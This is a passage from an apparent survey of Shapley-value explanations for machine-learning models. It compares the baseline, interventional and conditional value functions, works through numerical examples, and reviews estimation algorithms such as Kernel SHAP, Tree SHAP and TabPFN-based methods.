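Economists and computer scientists have tested such divisions with money or game rewards instead of model outputs. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial observers to divide earnings among three recipients. When the recipients were interchangeable, nearly all observers chose equal shares, which is the division that every solution the study considered gives. When the recipients differed, the average choice was a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value, with only about 37% of the weight on the Shapley value.

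One version of the study described three musicians who could earn $900 as a trio and nothing alone. The three possible duos could earn $800, $600 and $400. The musicians' Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200. The weight on the Shapley value was about 50% larger in this version, which implies average shares of roughly $355, $300 and $245.

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, come closest to testing whether people distinguish overlap from mutual dependence. Their 75 participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three fictional players of a video game. Two of the situations were these:

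| What the players could earn | Overlapping players | Dependent players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone, B alone, C alone | 40, 40, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B, A and C, B and C | 60, 60, 60 | 45, 15, 15 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley values of A, B, C | 25, 25, 10 | 25, 25, 10 |

In the first situation, any two players can earn the full amount, so the third is redundant. In the second, nobody earns anything alone and the full amount takes all three. The Shapley values are the same in both situations, but participants divided the rewards differently. They gave more unequal rewards when the players differed in what they could earn alone than when the players differed only in what they could earn in pairs. So people respond to a difference that averaging over orders removes. The same pattern appeared in two other sets of games, each with its own fixed Shapley values.

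The participants largely respected symmetry, giving interchangeable players equal rewards in 87% of the relevant divisions. They mostly rejected the null player axiom. In a second experiment with 74 people, only 11% of divisions gave nothing to a player who added nothing. For the sickness scores, by contrast, the most common answer gave the useless headache no credit. A likely reason is that a player, unlike a symptom, has some claim to a reward for taking part. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants remarked that groups in such video games usually share their loot equally, whatever each member contributed. Results about fair pay, including those from Lundberg and Lee's profit story, may therefore not carry over to explanations of models.

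### Fair shares and the effects of single features

If credit is symmetric and must add up to 1, smoke and heat must each get 1/2, regardless of what people prefer. Scoring each feature alone and leave-one-out are also symmetric, but their scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend both symmetry and a fixed total. They hold the features in an interaction equally responsible for it because the interaction needs all of them. They also note that a fixed total makes contributions easier to compare across inputs and models. The argument for symmetry is persuasive when only the model's logic is at issue, but the argument for a fixed total is weaker because it was borrowed from a setting with a budget. The three men have exactly $5 to divide, so the first two cannot receive $5 and $4. An alarm's output is not used up in this way, so it makes sense to say that either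 feature alone would have been enough to produce it.

The objection to 1/2 is that smoke never actually has that effect. Adding smoke changes the output by 1 if there is no heat and by 0 if there is. The average of 1/2 is the expected effect only if heat is equally likely to be absent or present when smoke is added, and that probability comes from the averaging rule rather than from data on buildings. Someone who wants to know what smoke can do alone needs the 1, while someone who wants to know what would be lost by removing it needs the 0. Taking the maximum or minimum over coalitions, instead of the average, gives those numbers. *MinShap* (2026) makes the point about removal for feature selection, where a feature that adds nothing once all the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value.

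Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging over every possible comparison is a sensible summary, because people find some comparisons more informative than others. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. Lipton argues that temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues regard his view as fundamentally at odds with dividing the prediction among all three factors.

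The Shapley values agree with Lipton's ranking more than this suggests. For a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature, and an all-zero baseline, temperature completes the conditions for long wings whenever at least one mutation has joined before it, which happens in four of the six orders. Each mutation completes them in only one order, where temperature comes first and that mutation second. The values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so temperature ranks well ahead.

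The sizes of the shares are harder to defend. In the OR alarm, the shares of smoke and heat add up to 1, which is how much the output drops when both are removed, so a user could recover the importance of the pair by adding. In the beetle example, removing both mutations also lowers the output by 1, but their shares add up to only 1/3. When a model also requires something else, the shares of alternative features no longer add up to the drop from removing them all.

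## What replaces an absent feature

The axioms don't specify what should replace an absent feature. Researchers mostly use one of three rules but disagree about which is right.

### Three value functions

The notation is as before, with "rest" for the features outside the coalition S and b for the baseline, which the user chooses.

- Baseline value function: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) − f(b). How does the output change when the features in S move from their values in b to their values in x?
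- Interventional value function: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] − E[f(X)]. How far would the output move, on average, if someone set the features in S to their values in x and left the others as they come?
- Conditional value function: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)]. How far should a person's expectation of the output move on learning only x's values for S?

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, uses a table of data to show the difference between the conditional and interventional versions. The conditional version keeps only the rows that match x on the features in S and averages the model's outputs for them. The interventional version keeps every row, overwrites the columns in S with x's values, and averages the model's outputs for the altered rows. The baseline version does the same overwriting on a single row.

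Sundararajan and Najmi show that interventional Shapley values are the average of baseline Shapley values over many baselines drawn from the data.

The interventional version comes in two forms. One takes the values of all the absent features from the same row, which preserves the correlations among them. The other, which Datta and colleagues used, draws each value separately and breaks those correlations too. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average output is 1/2 if both values come from one row and 1/4 if they come from separate draws. At (1, 1), the shares therefore sum to 1/2 under the first form and 3/4 under the second.

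### Two worked examples

Janzing and colleagues use an example with two features, each a fair coin flip, that always have the same value. The model returns the first and ignores the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the average output is 1/2. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average, so the two features' Shapley values must add up to 1/2.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
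| --- | --- | --- |
| v({1}) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({2}) | 1/2 | 0 |
| v({1,2}) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in v({2}), because learning the second coin's value reveals the first, while setting it by hand does not affect the first. Half the model runs used to compute the interventional v({1}) are on the pair (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. This doesn't distort the result here because the model ignores the second value.

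With imperfect correlation, the conditional shares change gradually as the correlation changes. An example is the model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, where both features are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The average output is 0, and the prediction for the input (1, 1) is 5. The interventional shares are 2 and 3 for every value of ρ, because each feature gets its weight times its distance from its average.

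For the conditional shares, one needs the expected value of each feature given the other. If x₁ = 1, the expected value of x₂ is ρ, so v({1}) = 2 + 3ρ. In the same way, v({2}) = 3 + 2ρ. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½[(2 + 3ρ) + (5 − 3 − 2ρ)] = 2 + ρ/2

φ₂ = ½[(3 + 2ρ) + (5 − 2 − 3ρ)] = 3 − ρ/2.

| Correlation ρ | Conditional share of x₁ | Conditional share of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
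| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The shares meet at 2.5 when the features become exact duplicates, whatever their weights in the model.

Rozenfeld gives the general formula for weights β₁ and β₂. The first feature gets β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂), and the second gets the same expression with the labels swapped. If the model doesn't use x₁ and returns 3x₂, x₁ still gets 1.5ρ at the input (1, 1), which is 1.35 out of 3 when ρ = 0.9.

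The formula also shows that correlation can push shares apart. At the input (1, −1), the interventional shares are 2 and −3, but at ρ = 0.9 the conditional shares are 4.25 and −5.25. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂, so the actual value of −1 is further below what was expected. Correlation thus makes each feature's share depend on the other features' values too, an effect that *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) derives for Gaussian features.

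### The causal argument for the interventional version

Janzing and colleagues base their case on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause makes three inputs rise and fall together. Someone who observes a high first input should expect the other two to be high, so the expected output reflects all three. But setting the first input high doesn't affect the other two, so any change in the output comes from the first. Causal theorists write the expected output after setting the first input as E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)], using Judea Pearl's do-operator.

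Estimating effects of this kind usually requires knowing what causes what, such as whether a higher income would also raise a loan applicant's savings. Janzing and colleagues avoid this requirement by separating the applicant's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Typing a different income into the form does not change the savings entry, even if a higher income would change the applicant's actual savings. The inputs cause the output, which is enough to prove that the do-expectation equals E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This result applies only to the program, so an applicant who wants to know what a real pay rise would do also needs a causal model of the world.

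Rozenfeld adds that when two features are correlated, the conditional shares average two causal accounts, one in which the first feature drives the second and one in which the second drives the first. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation, and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. This is a strong objection to reading conditional shares as effects, but a much weaker one to reading them as statements about information, since a correlated feature does carry information about the output.

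The same reply applies, though less convincingly, to the most common complaint, that features the model doesn't use receive credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The conditional version also gave credit to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about a fairness audit in which a model correctly ignores a protected attribute but the explanation makes it look as if the model used it.

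Kumar and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether such indirect influence is a fault. In redlining, a lender discriminates by neighbourhood, which stands in for race. An auditor looking for redlining wants race to get credit even if the lender's model doesn't take it as an input. The conditional version gives race that credit, but it can't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a proxy or a legitimate feature correlated with race.

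Conditional shares can also move in the wrong direction. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is f = 100x + y, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. At (1, 0), y gets a share of about +16. At (1, 1), where both y and the output are higher, y gets about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, which adds 100 to the output. The shares correctly reflect what y reveals about x, but a reader could easily conclude that raising y lowers the output.

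Their claim that conditional values violate additivity is less convincing. In their example, nearly all inputs have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and the explained input is a rare (5, 5). They explain y² as a function of y alone, which gives y a share of 22.5, and x as a function of x alone, which gives y nothing. For the sum y² + x, y gets 13.25. But if both features count as players for all three functions, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. So additivity holds as long as the list of players stays fixed. The example does show another difficulty, since someone has to decide which features to list and whether to include ones the model doesn't use.

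Sundararajan and Najmi's last objection concerns sparse data. If one estimates the conditional expectation by finding rows that match x, and every value in x is unique in the data, then any non-empty coalition matches only x itself. The first feature to join then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, so every feature ends up with the same share, however the model uses it. Adding a little noise to the diabetes data would therefore give body mass index and sex identical shares. Counting near-matches as well helps, but the shares then depend on the width of the matching window. Sundararajan and Najmi tried windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and saw no clear way to choose between them.

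This objection applies to the estimate, not the definition. In the Gaussian example, no two rows share a value either, yet the exact conditional shares are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which are equal only at ρ = 1. In practice, people rarely know the distribution, so they have to estimate it with methods that require further assumptions.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline version. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model instead of the game. Besides linearity, symmetry and zero credit for unused features, the list requires that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the shares. It also requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its share. The user still has to pick the baseline, which can be an advantage. For a refused loan, the user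 can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. When there is no obvious baseline, they suggest averaging over many, which leads back to the interventional version.

That version has its own problem with symmetry, according to Sundararajan and Najmi. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. At (2, 2), the first gets a share of 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the shares explain a departure from the average and the more unusual value contributes more to it. Their reply is convincing, and it applies equally to the conditional version, which gives the same shares when features are independent.

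### The predictive argument for the conditional version

Aas and colleagues intend v(S) to be the best estimate of the model's prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. If "best" means having the smallest expected squared error, this estimate is the conditional expectation. In the linear example with ρ = 0.9, someone who knows only that x₁ = 1 should estimate an output of 4.7, close to the actual prediction of 5. The interventional expectation is 2 because it does not account for the correlation between x₁ and x₂.

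In their example with real data, they trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, such as the average or largest balance over a year. The conditional and interventional versions gave similar shares to features that were nearly independent of the rest, but very different shares to strongly dependent features, such as the largest balance in the checking account. For one customer, the group of features that raised the risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under Kernel SHAP's interventional one.

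Aas and colleagues trust the conditional result because their method did better in simulations. But they measured error against exact conditional Shapley values, so the interventional version was bound to look inaccurate when features were correlated. Janzing and colleagues found the interventional version more accurate in experiments on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its average. That definition is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. Neither set of experiments can show which version is right, because each measures error against the values that one version produces.

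The main argument against the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs, which can make its explanations misleading about the model's behaviour on real ones. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. To value the coalition of the first two, the interventional version fixes them and draws the third from other rows. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third should be 6, but the draw may produce −1. The training data contain nothing like this, so the model's output there is more or less accidental, but it still enters the average. Rozenfeld's example of an impossible input is a person under 16 with a driving licence.

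Rozenfeld replies that this is a practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, rather than a flaw in the concept, and that better models could reduce it. That may be true for smooth models and mildly correlated features, but it is less plausible when the model's whole task is to detect broken correlations, as in a test in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020).

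One experiment used 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. For each point, a hidden coin flip set a level of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of that level. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite level. A trained outlier detector classified every point correctly. An explanation of an outlier succeeded if it gave its five largest shares to those first five features. The interventional version failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often.

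The cause was how the interventional version fills gaps. Replacing some features with values from other rows mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers. A person who asks why a point is an outlier wants to know which features break the usual pattern. An explanation that breaks the pattern everywhere can't identify them, even if its shares correctly describe how the detector reacts to such mixtures. Unlike the simulations above, this test uses a standard of correctness that doesn't presuppose either version.

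Frye and colleagues also see it as an advantage that two models with identical outputs on all real data get identical conditional explanations. In the coin example, a program that returns the second coin instead of the first gives the same output every time. Its conditional shares are still 1/4 and 1/4, while its interventional shares switch from 1/2 and 0 to 0 and 1/2. This switch is irrelevant if only behaviour on real inputs matters. But the two programs would behave differently if one column contained errors or the correlation weakened, so a developer might well want to know which column the program reads.

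Their third argument is that if a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the conditional value of a coalition depends only on how well its features predict the outcome. They checked this with a model that uses answers to ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs to predict whether a person has ever used LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracies. The results agreed with the conditional explanation of the original model, but not with the interventional one. Conditional shares can therefore provide information about the world, but only to the extent that the model is good.

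They argue that a feature's share, averaged over a whole data set, should equal the part of the model's accuracy that it contributes. One model used closely correlated lengths and weights to classify abalone, a kind of sea snail, as younger or older. One of its features had a large negative interventional average, which, taken literally, means that the feature makes the model worse. The conditional averages were all positive.

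### Does the purpose decide?

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" and count it as a reason to doubt Shapley values as a measure of feature importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the interventional version suits people who want to know about a particular model, while the conditional version suits those who want to know about the relationships in the data.

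One example uses NHANES, a large US health survey. A linear model trained on 25,535 people predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was deliberately left out. The interventional version gives body mass index a share of zero because the model has no such input. The conditional version gives shares much like the interventional ones when only the model's four features are players. When body mass index is added as a fifth player, it gets a substantial share and the other shares shrink.

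Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias, since a model can depend implicitly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded. They also note that checking correlations directly is a simpler way to find stand-ins for a sensitive attribute. A drawback is that an analyst can make waist circumference in the example look less important by adding correlated columns to the explanation, without changing the model.

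For the opposite purpose, they used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They conclude that the interventional version is more helpful to applicants who want to know what to change.

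The result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model of the log odds, setting a feature to its average removes exactly its weight times its distance from the average. That quantity is the feature's interventional share, so ranking by it puts the largest reductions first. The test therefore confirms what interventional shares mean, but it isn't independent evidence that they serve applicants better. Applicants also can't change entries on a form one at a time, because some features, such as age, are out of their control, and real changes in others may have side effects.

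The general advice is still sound, because the two versions answer different questions and many disputes come from mistaking one for the other. A bank that wants to know whether its program uses the gender column needs interventional or baseline shares, while a regulator who wants to know whether the decisions track gender, even through other features, learns more from conditional shares. But the interventional version is "true to the model" only as a mathematical function, which includes its outputs on inputs that never occur. Frye and colleagues deny that feeding a model such inputs is a controlled study of how it works.

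Conditional shares, the "true to the data" option, also have a weakness. They describe the data only through the model, so a poor model gives a poor description. In a simulated drug-response study, Chen and colleagues found that conditional shares picked out more of the relevant genes than interventional shares did. But interventional shares did about as well when the model was fitted with a regression method that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of hours. Knowing the purpose of an explanation therefore helps in choosing between the two versions, but doesn't always decide it. Chen and colleagues think the most promising approach is to rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two versions agree.

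### Rules that stay near the data

Other researchers have looked for a value function that ignores impossible inputs without giving credit for mere correlation. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest).

Unlikely combinations then have little effect. Yeh and colleagues call this formula the Joint Baseline value function, and derive it as the only one that satisfies a set of axioms requiring faithfulness to both the model and the data.

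However, the resulting shares explain the product of the model and the density, not the model itself. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two independent standard Gaussian features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2), which uses only x₁. The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product depends only on x₂. Averaging over baselines then gives x₁ a share of zero.

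Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the causal argument with Janzing, propose ManifoldShap instead. It keeps the interventional rule but discards any filled-in input that falls outside a chosen region Z, and averages the model's outputs over the rest:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) in Z] − E[f(X) | X in Z].

The region might be the smallest one that contains 99.9% of the data. A larger region brings the shares closer to the interventional ones, while a smaller one protects better against odd behaviour far from the data. In a test on a function that returns the first of two features with a correlation of 0.85, the unused second feature got the larger share for 4% of inputs, compared with more than 30% under the conditional version and about 20% under a variant of Yeh and colleagues' method.

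ManifoldShap helps least with exact duplicates. In the coin example, the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the second coin is set to 1 and the filled-in pair must lie in the region, the first coin must be 1 too. The expected output is then 1, as in the conditional version, and the shares are again 1/4 and 1/4. When one feature determines another, no realistic input changes only one of them, so a rule limited to realistic inputs can't be used to tell which of the two the model uses.

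### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still differ on which version to use by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) calls the conditional version standard in the field and sets the interventional version aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software, including Tree SHAP, default to the interventional version, and that much recent methodological work has adopted it for its causal meaning. However, the paper develops statistical tests for the conditional version. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (October 2026) uses the interventional version, written with the do-operator, but allows other choices.

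In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several versions of Shapley explanations for high-stakes decisions. They found the version that draws a value for each absent feature separately the clearest, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs than the usual interventional version. The paper suggests that people may find it easier to follow an explanation of the model alone than one that also involves the correlations in the data.

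## Computing SHAP values, and where redundancy strains the estimate

A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the value of every one. That means 1,024 values for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. The computation needed for each value depends on the value function. The baseline function runs the model once per coalition. The interventional function runs it once for every row of background data, which supplies values for the absent features. The conditional function requires an estimate of how the absent features depend on the present ones.

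In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare 24 algorithms by how they fill in absent features and how they avoid computing the full sum over all coalitions. Some sample coalitions and work for any model, while others use the structure of one kind of model.

### Sampling orders

The simplest method samples random orders of the features. For each order, it starts from a row of background data and changes the features to their values in x one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in output. It repeats this with new orders and new background rows, then averages the credits. Each order takes n + 1 model runs. The result is an unbiased estimate of the interventional Shapley values, or of the baseline Shapley values if the background row stays the same.

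Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled orders separately for each feature. This takes about twice as many runs, but it lets the program use more of them on the features whose contributions vary most. This helped in tests by Chen, Covert and colleagues on a data set with 280 features, many of which probably contributed almost nothing.

Shapley values for alternative features are hard to estimate this way because each feature's contribution varies widely between orders. If any one of ten features is enough to set off an alarm, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, but in every order one feature contributes 1 and the other nine contribute 0. After 100 orders, each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so the estimates can easily differ even though the true values are the same.

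A common remedy is to pair each order with its reverse. With two alternatives, each comes first once per pair, so a single pair gives the exact value of 1/2 for each. With ten alternatives, pairing reduces the standard error only from 0.030 to 0.028 for the same number of orders.

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing works. They split the value function into an odd part, [v(S) − v(all features outside S)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(all features outside S)]/2. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing removes the even part from the estimate. The alarm that needs either smoke or heat and the alarm that needs both have the same odd part: −1/2 for the empty coalition, 0 for each feature alone and 1/2 for the two together. The two alarms differ only in the even part, so their Shapley values are the same.

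### Kernel SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee turned the averaging into a regression. Their additive explanation predicts the output for any coalition as φ₀ plus the credits of the features present. Kernel SHAP chooses the credits that make these predictions fit the actual outputs best, by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition S is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

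where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the regression includes every coalition, the fitted credits are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found while writing the paper that econometricians had published a parallel result in 1988.

The weights are highest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight 0.0014. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite and the fit must be exact there. This forces φ₀ to equal the output with no features present, and φ₀ plus all the credits to equal the prediction. In practice, programs impose these two conditions as constraints.

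For the smoke-or-heat alarm, each single-feature coalition has a weight of 1/2, and the credits must add up to 1. The regression minimises ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)², which gives each feature a credit of 1/2. The fit then predicts an output of 1/2 for smoke alone, which is 1/2 below the true output of 1. For the alarm that needs both, the credits are the same, but the true output for smoke alone is 0, so the prediction is 1/2 too high. The two alarms differ in the regression's errors, which users don't normally see.

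With many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. It estimates interventional values, or baseline values if there is only one background row. Duplicate features don't cause multicollinearity in this regression, because its columns record which features are in each coalition, not their values.

Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of its 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than order sampling to reach the same accuracy, particularly with a penalty that pushes small credits towards zero. The penalty reduces the variance of the estimates but adds bias.

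### Linear SHAP and Tree SHAP

For a linear model, Linear SHAP needs no sampling, because the formula wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) gives the exact interventional values.

Tree SHAP handles each decision tree in a model separately and adds the results, as additivity allows. Its two forms estimate different things.

Interventional Tree SHAP takes one background row at a time and computes each leaf's contribution. An input reaches a given leaf only if certain features have *x*'s values and certain others have the background row's values. If *a* features must have *x*'s values and *b* must have the background row's, each of the *a* features gets the leaf's output times (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)!, and each of the *b* features gets minus the output times *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)!.

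A tree for the smoke-or-heat alarm might check smoke first, and check heat only if there is no smoke. Take a fire with both smoke and heat, and an all-zero background row. The "smoke" leaf is reached only when smoke is present, so it adds 1 to smoke's SHAP value. The "no smoke, but heat" leaf is reached only when heat is present and smoke is absent, so it adds 1/2 to heat's value and −1/2 to smoke's. Each feature's total is 1/2, although the fire never reaches the second leaf. These values are exact for the chosen background rows, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of rows.

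Path-dependent Tree SHAP needs no background data because it uses the number of training rows that reached each node. To value a coalition, it moves down the tree and, at each split, follows x's branch if the split feature is in the coalition. Otherwise, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

Researchers often describe this form as conditional. *Shapley Values* (2025) does so, and Chen, Covert and colleagues list it as a biased estimate of conditional values. But a feature that no tree splits on never affects the path, so it gets zero, however well it predicts the other features. If a tree splits only on the first of the two coins that always match, the conditional shares are 1/4 each, whereas path-dependent Tree SHAP gives 1/2 and 0, the same as the interventional version. With duplicate features, the result therefore depends on which copies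 the trees happened to split on.

Even when a tree uses both features, the counts can give the wrong conditional value. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six training rows: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. The tree splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2. Of the three rows where feature 2 is 0, two have feature 1 equal to 0, so the branch for feature 1 = 0 should have weight 2/3. The algorithm gives it 1/2, because three of the six rows take that branch at the first split.

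The error also affects the features' shares. Suppose this tree returns 1 for (0, 0) and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for (0, 0).

| | Conditional | Interventional | Path-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average output | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Output with only feature 1 present | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Output with only feature 2 present | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
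| Shapley value of feature 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The two features are interchangeable in both the model and the data, and both standard value functions give them equal shares. But the path-dependent form gives a larger share to the feature at the top of the tree. A tree that computed the same function but split on feature 2 first would reverse the shares.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP explains a neural network by working backwards from its output. For each simple component, it computes a multiplier for each input by dividing the input's Shapley value by the input's deviation from its reference value. It then multiplies these multipliers along each path from the output to an input feature, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's deviation. The result approximates baseline Shapley values when there is one reference input, and interventional Shapley values when averaged over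 many.

Deep SHAP's approximation can go wrong when features overlap. In Lundberg and Lee's profit story, two men got x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4 questions right and earned the higher score as profit, so their Shapley values are 3 and 2. If a network computes the maximum in a single unit, Deep SHAP uses the exact Shapley values for that unit and returns 3 and 2. But a network can also compute the maximum as x₂ plus the positive part of x₁ − x₂. With a reference of zero, both multipliers along x₁'s path are 1, so x₁ gets 5. The two paths from x₂ contribute −4 and +4, so x₂ gets 0. These credits still add up to 5, and more computation would not change them.

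### Estimating conditional values

As Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out, the data rarely include enough rows that match x exactly to estimate conditional values directly. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe several ways around this:

- The Gaussian method estimates the features' means and covariances, and draws absent values from the resulting conditional distribution.
- The copula method models the dependence between features in the same way, but lets each feature keep its own distribution.
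- The empirical method averages over training rows that resemble x on the present features.
- Generative models, such as variational autoencoders, learn to produce realistic values for the absent features.
- Regression methods predict the model's output directly from the present features, with either a separate regression for each coalition or one surrogate model for all of them.

Several of these methods become less reliable when features are near-duplicates. The Gaussian formula inverts the covariance matrix of the present features, which has no inverse if two of them are exact duplicates. For two features with correlation ρ, the inverse contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. Small errors in the estimated covariances can therefore have large effects, especially when the two values in x differ more than usual. The empirical method is also less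 reliable in that case, because few training rows contain a similar difference.

Estimates from sampled orders also converge more slowly when features are correlated. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues tested this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ on Gaussian features, so they knew the exact conditional expectations. They estimated the Shapley values 20 times at each sample size and measured how much the estimates varied. With independent features, the estimates were exactly 1, 2 and 3 even at the smallest sample size. The higher the correlation, the more slowly they converged.

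The two-feature model 2x₁ + 3x₂ shows why. At the input (1, 1), the conditional version credits x₁ with 2 + 3ρ if it joins first and 2 − 2ρ if it joins second. With no correlation, both credits are 2. At ρ = 0.9 they are 4.7 and 0.2, so the credit from a single order is a poor estimate of their average, 2.45. The interventional version credits x₁ with 2 in either order, whatever the correlation. Duplicate features therefore slow convergence for conditional values even in an additive model. Alternative features slow it under any value function in which they remain alternatives.

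For linear models with Gaussian features, Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by separating the part that involves coalitions from the input being explained. Computing that part exactly still takes exponential time, but a program has to do it only once. Each explanation then takes a few matrix multiplications.

### Tabular foundation models

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition has been among the most accurate ways to estimate conditional Shapley values, but training a neural network for each one takes too long. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN reads a table of examples and predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. For each coalition, the researchers gave it only that coalition's columns, with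 the explained model's outputs as the outcomes.

They first simulated eight Gaussian features with neighbouring correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and a model with curved effects and pairwise interactions. They trained on 1,000 rows and explained 250 others, for which they could calculate the true values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. The Gaussian-type methods were even more accurate, helped by assuming the right distribution, but they became much worse when the researchers switched to a different one. Using one TabPFN prediction instead of averaging eight cut the total time from 210 seconds to 64, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

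The errors of the separate regressions fell as the correlation rose, probably because the present features then contain more information about the absent ones. Near-duplicates can therefore make a coalition's value easier to predict, even though they make some calculations unstable and slow down sampling.

Because the true conditional values are unknown for real data, the researchers measured the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated coalition values. This gap tends to be smallest for the best conditional estimates.

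| Data set (features) | TabPFN error | TabPFN time | Comparison method | Its error | Its time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abalone (8) | 1.142 | 4 minutes | Variational autoencoder | 1.180 | 12 hours |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.125 | 12 minutes | Linear regression | 0.126 | 2 seconds |
| Wine (11) | 0.129 | 29 minutes | Random forest | 0.071 | 9 hours |
| Adult income (14) | 0.029 | 3 days | Boosted trees | 0.026 | 35 days |

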